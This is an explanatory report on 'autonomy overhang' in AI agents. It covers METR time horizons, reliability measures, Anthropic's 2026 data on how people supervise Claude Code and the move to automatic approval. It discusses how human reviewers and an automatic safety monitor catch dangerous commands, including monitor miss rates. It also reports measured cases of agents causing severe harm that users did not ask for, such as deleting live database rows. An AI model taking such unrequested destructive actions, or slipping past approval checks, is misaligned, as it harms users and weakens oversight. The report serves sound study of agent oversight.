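# Autonomy overhang in AI agents: unused capability, excess permission and their risks

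## What agents can do, what they may do and what they do

An AI agent has an autonomy overhang when it could reliably do more work on its own than the people in charge of it permit, or than they let it do in practice. For example, an agent might be able to repair a website overnight, but its owner's settings require a human to confirm every change. Some people consider this unused capability a hazard, because a change of settings or habits could release it all at once. Others consider it a sensible safety margin, or a waste of money. An agent can also have more freedom than it can reliably handle. Both conditions occurred in real deployments during 2025 and 2026.

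A chatbot produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code or sending messages. This definition follows Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no widely accepted definition and noted that even the leading companies emphasize different things. OpenAI emphasizes that the system works independently, while Anthropic, in another definition, emphasizes that the language model directs its own process. Defining agents by their use of tools leaves open how independent they are, which is useful for comparing agents with different degrees of independence.

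Suppose a small online shop uses an agent to maintain its website. The shop's owner is the deployer, the person or organization that puts an agent to work and sets what it may do. One evening a customer complains that the checkout page charges sales tax twice. The agent can read the complaint, find and correct the faulty line of code, test the correction and put the new version on the live site. But the owner's settings require it to send an approval prompt, a request for a human to allow one action, before the last step. The owner approves the fix at breakfast, after the shop has overcharged customers all night. Deploying fixes to live web applications is common enough that it formed its own cluster when Anthropic sorted nearly a million tool calls from its customers' traffic.

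### Capability and reliability

Capability is what an agent can do when only its own ability limits it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the best-known measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The nonprofit evaluator METR describes its method on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human working time. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon.

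The hours in a five-hour horizon describe how hard a task is for a human, not how long the agent can run unattended. Agents usually finish several times faster. A deployer also can't assume that the agent is fit for every job shorter than five hours. METR (2026) noted that some jobs are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, and that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length. The horizon also varies with the kind of work, and was 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on seeing the screen than for software.

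METR's older set of tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Its November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that models did worse on tasks that called for judgment than on coding. The update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concluded that capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

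Reliability is how often an agent completes a given kind of task without a failure that matters. An average success rate is a poor guide to it. Suppose two agents each complete half of their tasks. One always succeeds at the same half and always fails at the rest, while the other has an even chance on every task. A deployer can safely give the first agent the tasks it always completes, but can't safely give the second agent any of them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference with a consistency score. The agent attempts each task several times, and its score for that task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. The score is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time, so the first agent averages 1 and the second 0. Real agents fall in between. METR found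 that, on tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Consistency is one of four parts of reliability in Rabanser and colleagues' scheme, which they drew from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. The others are robustness (whether the agent copes with reworded instructions and faulty tools), predictability (whether its stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how bad its failures are). They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, one of general assistant tasks and one of simulated customer service. Accuracy rose a good deal over that period, but overall reliability rose only a little, and hardly at all on the assistant tasks. The study used only two benchmarks,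 with one software setup on each, but its finding fits a report from the research group Epoch AI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

The reliability an agent needs depends on how much harm a failure would do and who would catch it. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be a useful assistant, because a human checks its output, but an unacceptable replacement for that human. An agent's reliable capability is therefore the set of jobs it does reliably enough for its deployer. Two deployers with different requirements can disagree about how much of the same agent's capability is unused, even if both are right about how it performs.

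### Permission and exercised autonomy

Permission is what a deployer allows an agent to do without asking a human first, and it does not follow from capability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make independently of an agent's capability. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) puts capability and permission on separate scales, so a deployer can limit an agent's permission to a step below its capability rating. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organizations that deploy agents, lists three conditions for deployment: evidence that the technology can do the job, permission under law, contract and company policy, and a named decision to accept the remaining risk. Meeting one does not establish the others. The shop owner might be sure that the agent's fixes are good and still be unable to let it deploy them alone, because a contract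 with a payment company requires a human to approve changes to the checkout.

An agent can get permission for one action at a time, through approval prompts, or for many actions at once. Under automatic approval, software rather than a human decides whether an action goes ahead.

Exercised autonomy is how far an agent works without human direction in real use. It can fall short of what is permitted. For example, the shop owner might turn on automatic approval but keep giving the agent five-minute jobs and watching it do them. It can also exceed the written permission. If the owner clicks yes on every prompt within two seconds, the settings still require human approval, but nobody is checking the code. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which proposes a common vocabulary for institutions that use agents, places a deployment in the tier for human-approved work only if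 the approval log shows that people weigh the requests. If the log shows that they accept requests reflexively, the deployment goes into the next, more autonomous tier, whatever the settings require.

Exercised autonomy is therefore a property of a deployment. The same model can have a lot of it in one company and hardly any in another. Anthropic describes autonomy as the result of the model's behavior, how the user supervises it and the product's design together. Some of the literature uses the word differently. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) uses "autonomy" to mean how complex a task an agent can reliably handle without help, which is the same as reliable capability.

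### A gap with two sides

An overhang is the amount by which an agent's reliable capability exceeds its permission or its exercised autonomy. Excess permission is the amount by which an agent's permission exceeds its reliable capability. The gap thus has a sign, like a bank balance, and one agent can be in credit on one job and overdrawn on another. Here is the shop's agent on four jobs, with invented figures:

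| Job | Success rate | Rate the owner needs | May it act without asking? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying a small code fix | 99% | 98% | No | Overhang |
| Correcting spelling on help pages | 99% | 90% | Yes | Match |
| Restructuring the customer database | 90% | 99.9% | Yes | Excess permission |
| Negotiating prices with a supplier | 60% | 95% | No | Match |

The situation in the database entry can easily arise, though it looks reckless. The owner once gave the agent an administrator's password so that it could read the order records, and the same password lets it rewrite them. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate a computer as a person would, reports that in the systems it covers, broad access without strong checks meant that even moderate mistakes in reasoning could do serious damage without any bad intent.

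Averaging over the four jobs would hide both errors. "Amount" is also imprecise, since capability and permission have no common unit. The comparison is clear enough for a single job, but for a whole agent or industry it depends on which jobs one counts and how heavily one weights them.

Researchers who studied autopilots and factory controls described both errors decades ago. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined disuse as the neglect or underuse of automation and misuse as overreliance on it. They noted that disuse commonly starts when people get so many false alarms that they stop paying attention to them. They also described a third error, abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without considering how well the remaining humans can do their part. Abuse can lead to disuse or misuse. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) linked disuse and misuse to trust. One of its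 examples of misuse is the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. The ship's automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Its example of disuse comes from paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

Lee and See plot people's trust in automation against its capability. On the diagonal, trust matches capability. Points above it represent overtrust, which leads to misuse, and points below it represent distrust, which leads to disuse. They add that trust varies in its "functional specificity". A person whose trust is highly specific relies on the parts of a system that work and watches the parts that do not. Someone with one overall opinion of the system will trust some of its functions too much and others too little. A deployer with a single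 switch for all of an agent's actions has the same problem, however well they judge each job.

The old terms match the new ones closely but not completely. Trust is an attitude, which Lee and See distinguish from the act of relying on something, whereas permission is a decision. A deployer may have legal reasons to withhold permission from an agent it trusts, or may hurriedly grant permission to one it doubts.

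### From spare hardware to spare autonomy

In discussions of AI, "overhang" first referred to computers. *Hardware overhang* (2018), an entry by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, describes a situation in which plenty of computing hardware already exists when someone writes the software for powerful AI. The owners of the first such system could then run many copies of it at once on existing machines. *Computing Overhang*, from LessWrong, the online forum where much of this debate took place, emphasizes new algorithms that suddenly make far better use of existing computers. The term never acquired a settled meaning. *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a post from the same debate, reports that its writer's friends gave different answers when asked what the term meant, and advises people to define it or stop using it.

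The most familiar use of the word "overhang" comes from proposals to pause AI development. Suppose governments banned progress in AI for five years while chips kept improving. When the ban ended, developers could immediately train systems with far more computing power than before, and capabilities might leap to where they would have been without the ban, leaving society little time to adjust. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes this worry but finds no good precedent for it in the history of technology.

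In early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both applied the word "overhang" to existing AI systems. In January, OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) used "capability overhang" for the gap between what AI can do and the value that people and countries get from it. In February, Anthropic used "deployment overhang" for autonomy that models could handle but do not exercise. Anthropic's term is closer to the subject of this report, because OpenAI's concerns benefits, and a person can benefit greatly from an agent that is allowed little autonomy.

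The idea of something building up behind a barrier carried over from hardware to agents, but the barrier is different. After a pause, developers would still have to build and train the more powerful systems. Agents already have the capability, so a release (a change that lets them use it) may require only a new default setting. When Anthropic did its study, its coding agent, Claude Code, asked users to approve each action unless they had changed the settings.

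### The overhang argument

The case for treating unused capability as a danger has five premises.

1. Agents can reliably do more than their deployers permit.
2. The limit is mainly permission, which can change quickly.
3. Better tooling, growing trust or competition will change it.
4. Safeguards and institutions adjust more slowly.
5. Harm therefore arrives before protection.

Allowing an agent to do work it does reliably can still cause harm, because more work means more errors. For example, a web-hosting company might offer the shop's agent to thousands of customers, and 1% of the agent's small fixes might break something. While owners must approve each fix, they get through 100 a day, and the company's support staff deal with one broken site a day. The company then switches everyone to automatic approval, and the agents deploy 2,000 fixes a day. The model and its error rate are the same,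 but 20 sites now break every day, and hiring and training more support staff takes months. If the switch does not distinguish between jobs, it may also let the agents do jobs they do badly, which would immediately turn part of the overhang into excess permission.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives a more general form of premise 4. It defines a "capability-control gap" as the consequential capability of AI systems minus society's combined capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control. Sienicki and Sienicki regard the subtraction as shorthand, because neither quantity has an agreed scale. They also caution that a widening gap does not itself prove control inadequate, since existing safeguards may have a safety margin. Premise 5 is worded as a conclusion, but it adds the claim that this margin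 runs out before the safeguards catch up.

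## Anthropic's February 2026 measurement of agent autonomy

Premise 1 of the overhang argument is that agents can reliably do more than their deployers permit. Testing it requires knowing both what agents can do and what people let them do. By early 2026, evaluators had published many capability tests, but people outside the AI companies knew little about how people used agents. On February 18, Anthropic published figures from its own products and concluded that they pointed to a "significant deployment overhang".

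### What Anthropic could see

Much of the evidence comes from Claude Code. Because Anthropic runs this product, it can follow entire sessions and see when users approve actions, interrupt the agent, or leave it alone. Nearly all of these sessions are for software engineering. The turn-length and approval figures cover only interactive sessions, in which a person types requests and the agent responds. They exclude unattended sessions run by scripts, where the agent probably works with the least supervision.

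The other source was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, the interface through which thousands of other companies build Claude into their own agents. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. The sample covers more varied work than Claude Code does, though nearly half of it was still software engineering. Anthropic could not join the calls into sessions, so it could see an agent issue a refund and the conversation leading up to it, but not whether an employee of the customer's company reviewed the refund afterwards.

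Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading customers' data, so they had Claude classify it. For each tool call, Claude estimated how risky the action was, how independently the agent was working and whether a human was involved. The researchers checked these labels against internal data where they could. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none, for example when the agent was moderating a message another person had written. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds.

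### How long agents worked and how closely people watched

Anthropic's main measure was the length of a turn, the time from when Claude starts working to when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then declined from mid-January to about 42 minutes.

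People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also give the agent harder jobs that need more correction.

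The approval figures also don't establish that users' trust grew. They cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have been more permissive than others from the beginning. The figures predate Claude Code's switch to automatic approval later in 2026.

Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Over the same period, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest category of tasks doubled.

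Claude Code partly limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason, at 35% of stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Requests for missing credentials or access made up 12%, and requests for approval 11%. Many of these stops would have happened even if users had granted every permission in advance, because the agent did not know what the user wanted.

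On the public API, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Only 0.8% of actions, such as emailing a customer, appeared irreversible. That is still about 8,000 actions in the sample, and the share would probably be higher if counted by job, because an agent that edits 300 files and then emails one customer contributes 300 reversible actions and one irreversible one. However, Anthropic suspected that many of the riskiest actions were security tests in which nothing real was at stake.

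### From longer turns to an overhang

Anthropic reasoned that if turn length depended only on the model's capability, it would jump with each new model release. It rose smoothly instead, so other things must have contributed, such as growing trust, more ambitious tasks and a better product. If users could get longer turns without a new model, the existing models must have had capability to spare. Anthropic's internal figures seemed to support this, since its staff intervened less and got better results.

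*AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article in The Decoder, pointed out that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, have made similar arguments. All three companies would profit if customers handed more work to AI. Anthropic's conclusion therefore needs more support than the smooth curve, though this financial interest doesn't make its data wrong.

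Users do not all change models on the same day. If they switch over several weeks, a sudden jump in what they can do with the agent will look gradual. Claude Code's user base also doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suggests this may be one reason the longest turns got shorter. It also suggests that people may have returned to tightly defined work after spending the holidays on hobby projects. But if changes in the mix of people and projects can explain the fall, they can also explain part of the rise, which peaked in early January.

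Later data confirm that the work people did with Claude Code was changing. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Operating software, including deployment and monitoring, grew from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis together roughly doubled to about 20%. Anthropic also estimated what each session's work would have cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average rose by 27%. People who give the agent bigger jobs will see longer turns even if they trust it no more than before.

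Product improvements are harder to interpret. If an update to Claude Code helps the agent keep track of a long job, one could describe the update as releasing capability the model already had. One could equally describe it as adding capability, because the agent includes both the model and its software, and October's agent could not have done the job. Anthropic's data cannot separate the effect of such an update from that of a user's decision to supervise less closely. Only the user's decision clearly shows that the agent could already do more than people let it do.

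Turn length is also only a rough measure of autonomy, as Anthropic says. A faster model, or an agent that splits its work among several subagents, can do more independent work in a shorter turn. A long turn can mean that the agent is stuck. In 17% of interruptions, users stepped in because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much.

The staff figures are better evidence because they include a measure of success. But METR added measurements of three successive Claude models between August and December 2025. If people supervised the agent less as it became more capable, the gap between its autonomy and its capability may never have been large. Anthropic's employees are also unusually well placed to know what Claude can do. All of the data come from one company's models, so they don't show whether people treat other companies' agents the same way.

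Turn length doesn't measure whether the long turns went well, but the follow-up study provides some evidence on success. It counted a session as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had got what they wanted and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. Sessions in which the user seemed to be a novice at the task met this standard 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. The rates of at least partial success, a looser standard, were 77% for novices and 91% to 92% for the others. The true success rate for a competent user is somewhere between about 30% and 92%, depending on how many good results left no hard evidence and how much a partial success is worth, and that range is too wide to establish reliability.

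Each prompt from a novice set off about five actions, compared with 12 for an expert. Novices also failed more often, even when Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work and similar value. An agent's reliable capability depends partly on who is instructing it, and some of the capability that novices appear to leave unused is not available to them.

### Five hours and 42 minutes

Anthropic also compared its figures with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, software tasks that would take a human nearly five hours. In Anthropic's data, the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warned that human task time and agent running time are not directly comparable, and a footnote says it does "not attempt to reason across these metrics". The main text nevertheless concludes that the two together suggest people give models less latitude than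 they can handle, which seems to require some reasoning across them.

The result of a more careful comparison depends on how often the user needs the agent to succeed. METR first estimated that Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. (In March 2026 METR corrected a fitting mistake that had affected its measurements.) As an illustration, suppose a user lets Opus 4.5 work for 42 minutes on a job that would also take a human 42 minutes. If the user accepts a 50% chance of success, the agent could have taken a job 247 minutes longer, which is a large overhang. If the user needs an 80% chance, the job is already 15 minutes too long, so the user has given the agent excess permission.

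However, agents usually work several times faster than humans. If this one is four times as fast, it does 168 minutes of human work in its 42 minutes. The table shows the gap in minutes of human working time, with overhang as positive and excess permission as negative.

| Success rate the user needs | Longest suitable job | Gap if the agent works at human speed | Gap if it works four times as fast |
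|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 min (METR) | +247 min | +121 min |
| 80% | 27 min (METR) | −15 min | −141 min |
| 99% | 4 min (formula below) | −38 min | −164 min |

If an agent worked at about seven times human speed, the overhang would disappear even at 50%. Comparing five hours directly with 42 minutes therefore makes the overhang look bigger than it is. Other factors make it look smaller. A long turn may include long waits for tests to run, and a user who answers the agent's questions can rescue a job that the agent would have failed alone.

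METR does not publish a 99% horizon, so the last row relies on a simple model. Assume that the agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a job, however much it has already done. Its chance of success then halves each time the job gets longer by one 50% horizon, written T50. The chance of completing a job of length *t* is 2 to the power of −*t*/T50. Setting this equal to the required success rate *p* and solving for *t* gives the longest suitable job:

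T(*p*) = T50 × log₂(1/*p*)

With a T50 of 289 minutes, the formula gives a task length of about 93 minutes at 80% success and 4 minutes at 99%. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 99% shortens the task by a factor of about 70.

METR's estimate at 80% is 27 minutes, well below the formula's 93. The formula assumes that longer tasks are harder only because they offer more opportunities to fail. But difficulty also depends on the steps involved, so an agent may fail a short task that contains a step it can't do and complete a long one made up of steps it does well. Opus 4.5 did comparatively well on METR's long tasks and failed some of the shorter ones, so its success rate fell more gradually with task length than the formula predicts. It dropped to 80% at a short task length and to 50% only at a much longer one.

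The 27-minute figure is also uncertain. METR's curve has only two adjustable parameters, so a model that improves on long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon even if it does no worse on short ones. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve, and found that tasks that take a human 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. When difficulty barely increases with task length, a small change in an agent's success rate can change its 80% horizon a lot. The choice of curve matters even more at 99%. Extending a curve of METR's type through the two published horizons for Opus 4.5 gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds instead of four minutes. Neither number was measured, so a deployer who needs 99% reliability would have to test the agent on the actual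 job.

The typical turn lasts only 45 seconds. Even if the agent works four times as fast as a human, that is three minutes of human work, well within the 80% horizon and just within the formula's estimate of the 99% horizon. Most Claude Code users could probably hand over somewhat larger jobs without losing much reliability. They may not have larger jobs to hand over, though, since a turn also ends quickly when the user asked for something small.

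### Capability since the study

The capability figures were soon out of date. METR added a measurement of Claude Opus 4.6 two days after Anthropic published its study. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the model's 50% time horizon as about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model's horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too conservative.

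According to Newsroom America, METR's original plot showed that the length of tasks leading models could complete, known as their time horizon, was doubling every four months, or growing eightfold in a year, and METR's November 2026 update found some capabilities still growing exponentially. The growth rate is more certain than any one model's time horizon. When *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. Individual horizons, though, could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong.

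If horizons grow eightfold while people's habits stay the same, the overhang must grow, at least for work like METR's tasks. But those tasks mostly have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR's update also included work that calls for judgment, where feedback is slow or success is hard to define. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and according to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

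This weakness affects planning, the part of the work that people have mostly kept for themselves. In the sessions that Anthropic analyzed for its follow-up, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, while Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. METR's well-specified tasks come with much of the planning already done, so a long horizon on them is evidence that agents can carry out bigger plans, but much weaker evidence about whether they could take over the planning.

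Results from real workplaces are also less impressive than the time horizons. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company's agents could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's November figures, reported by Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, showed that this ability was uneven. Without human help, the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks that involved running trained models (inference).

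Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such internal data from OpenAI and Google with the horizons expected from the same models' benchmark scores. At 80% success, the expected horizons were 33 times as long as the real one at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. Naam also estimated that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on September 1, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which is therefore about 12 minutes. The exact ratios are uncertain because the benchmark horizons were converted from a general capability index rather than measured directly. Naam's reply to critics addresses this objection and another, that Anthropic's models might be far ahead of those from the two companies in the data. Still, a conversion error would have to be enormous to account for a factor of 33. If the real figure is anywhere near 12 minutes, a deployer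 who judges an agent's reliability from a benchmark chart is likely to give it excess permission.

### How far premise 1 holds

Premise 1 holds for short software jobs whose results are easy to check. Most Claude Code turns were far shorter than the tasks Opus 4.5 could usually complete, models have improved a great deal since, and Claude Code's default settings at the time required approval for every action, even trivial ones. Those settings are better evidence for the premise than the 45-minute turns, because they limited what the agent was allowed to do. Turn length reflects how much autonomy the agent used, which can be low because users didn't ask for more.

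The evidence does not establish an overhang for long jobs that need a high success rate or for work that depends on judgment, and some of it suggests excess permission in those cases. Anthropic was probably right that people were leaving some capability unused in early 2026, but neither its data nor the five-hour horizon shows how much. A deployer would have to know how often the agent succeeds at the particular job with the people who will be instructing it, and few had measured that.

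## Claude Code's switch to automatic approval in 2026

In February 2026, Claude Code still asked users to approve each action by default. By the end of September, software made most of those decisions by default on every plan. The switch tests premises 2 and 3 of the overhang argument. Premise 2 is that the limit on agents is mainly permission, which can change quickly. Premise 3 is that better tooling, growing trust or competition will change it.

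### From option to default

In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described two ways that people tired of approval prompts could already avoid them. They could run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage, but a sandbox takes work to set up and doesn't suit jobs that need network access. They could also use bypass mode, in which Claude Code does almost everything without asking and nothing checks its actions. Anthropic considered this mode unsafe in most situations.

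On March 24, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced automatic approval as a preview for customers on the Team plan. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews potentially harmful actions before they run and blocks those that are destructive or go beyond what the user asked for. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

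For the next few months, auto mode was optional. Customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud could turn it on from the first week of June, according to Anthropic (2026). It became generally available on July 10. On August 7, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave a week's notice that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode. The change took effect on August 14, as Hall reported in *PSA* (2026) on the technology site 9to5Mac.

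People who had chosen a different default kept it, although Claude Code might ask them once whether they wanted to switch. The change therefore mostly affected people who had never made a choice. Vonk, who had adopted the feature by June, welcomed it in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (2026) but pointed out that a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it. Anthropic's *Changelog* lists a bug, since fixed, that let a stray keypress in an unattended session accept the offer to switch before anyone had read it.

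Enterprise customers and people who use Claude through the API or another company's cloud kept their approval prompts for longer, so that administrators could review the change. Anthropic planned to switch them within a month but took about seven weeks. According to Anthropic's release notes, auto mode became the default for interactive sessions on other companies' clouds on September 25 and on every plan and provider on September 28. The main exception is organizations that Anthropic has configured to comply with HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Their sessions still start with approval prompts.

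On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, again for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic noted in the announcement that its published safety data cover only Claude Code. People use the apps for other kinds of work, so the data are weaker evidence of how well automatic approval performs there.

Anthropic has continued to both loosen and tighten permissions. On September 29 it extended the automatic approval default to some unattended runs, which scripts start and no human watches. A later version, out by November 20, returned those runs to manual approval, so an action that needs approval does not run unless someone has arranged for it in advance. But since November 9, add-ons that Claude writes have been able to turn on in auto mode without needing approval.

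Many users may not have noticed the switch. Ganglani (2026), in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules*, presented the all-plan default as news on November 23, eight weeks after it took effect, and wrote that almost nobody had caught it. That is one blogger's impression, and Claude Code does show a notice the first time it starts a session in auto mode by default, though in a terminal the notice appears only once. Ganglani also warned that teams that had installed the update now had looser safety. Whether they did depends on how they had been handling approval prompts.

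### What users had already allowed

In March, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of approval prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Anthropic attributes much of this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to requests after seeing many harmless ones.

A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because most of the requests were probably harmless. If 97% of them should have been approved, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. Anthropic therefore compared the permission prompts with the plans Claude presents for a piece of work, which users reject 39% of the time. This suggests that users read plans more closely, but they may also reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design, whereas they rarely have a reason to reject a routine command.

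Users' settings are better evidence of how much they had stopped checking. By June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let Claude Code run certain shell commands (text instructions to the operating system) without asking, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Some of these rules are narrow, such as one that only lets the agent run a project's tests. But Anthropic reported that 5% allowed any shell command, and that another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a program can issue shell commands itself.

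It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If only of rule-writers, about a quarter of all users had a very broad rule. Either way, a large minority of users had let Claude Code act almost freely while nominally still approving its actions.

Anthropic found that 62% of users had used bypass mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. This continued a pattern from the February study, in which experienced users approved everything automatically more often than beginners did.

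The new default therefore had different effects on different people:

| What the user did before | What the new default changed |
|---|---|
| Read every prompt carefully | Software took over from a careful reviewer |
| Approved prompts without reading them | Software began checking actions that nobody had really checked |
| Wrote broad rules but never set a default mode | Claude Code set those rules aside, so many commands that used to run freely now faced a check |
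| Chose bypass mode as a default | Nothing, unless the user accepted the offer to switch |

Ganglani's warning applies to users who review the agent's actions carefully. The change reduced the agent's freedom for users with broad permission rules. It had the least effect on sessions in bypass mode, where the agent has the most freedom, because starting Claude Code in that mode overrides the default.

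### A test of ordinary reviewers

In its March post, Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approve each action. It intended auto mode for the first group, and for tasks where careful review was not worth the trouble. Less than five months later, Anthropic made it the default for careful reviewers too. Its case now depended only on the automatic check being as good as an ordinary reviewer, rather than a careful one.

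To test how well ordinary reviewers catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the automatic check.

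The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while the automatic check stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, and the remaining figures in this table follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Keeping the human as a second reviewer would have added little in this study. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the check allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone.

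Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check did equally well throughout. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the testers' decline, but careless testers may also have been more common among those who saw the dangerous command late, because people who click through prompts quickly reach the fiftieth sooner.

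Developers at work would probably read the commands more closely than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and had no code or data to lose. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being watched, and the commands were plainly dangerous, both of which should have helped them catch the commands. The true catch rate for developers at work could be well above 13.6%, but it would have to be more than six times that to match the check's rate.

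Anthropic reported that the check missed 11% of the commands in this study, 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions in its March tests, and 7% of synthetic attacks in a stress test with Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Anthropic ran or paid for all of this testing and had a commercial interest in the results, but it published the unflattering 17% figure and called it "the honest number".

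### Harm in real sessions

The tester study measured whether people stop a deliberately planted dangerous command. To measure how often agents do harm in ordinary use, Anthropic separately examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged for review. It included only accounts whose owners had agreed to let it analyze their data.

An AI model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live company database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. Anthropic used the second score to set aside harm that users had requested. Harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those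 with automatic approval. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

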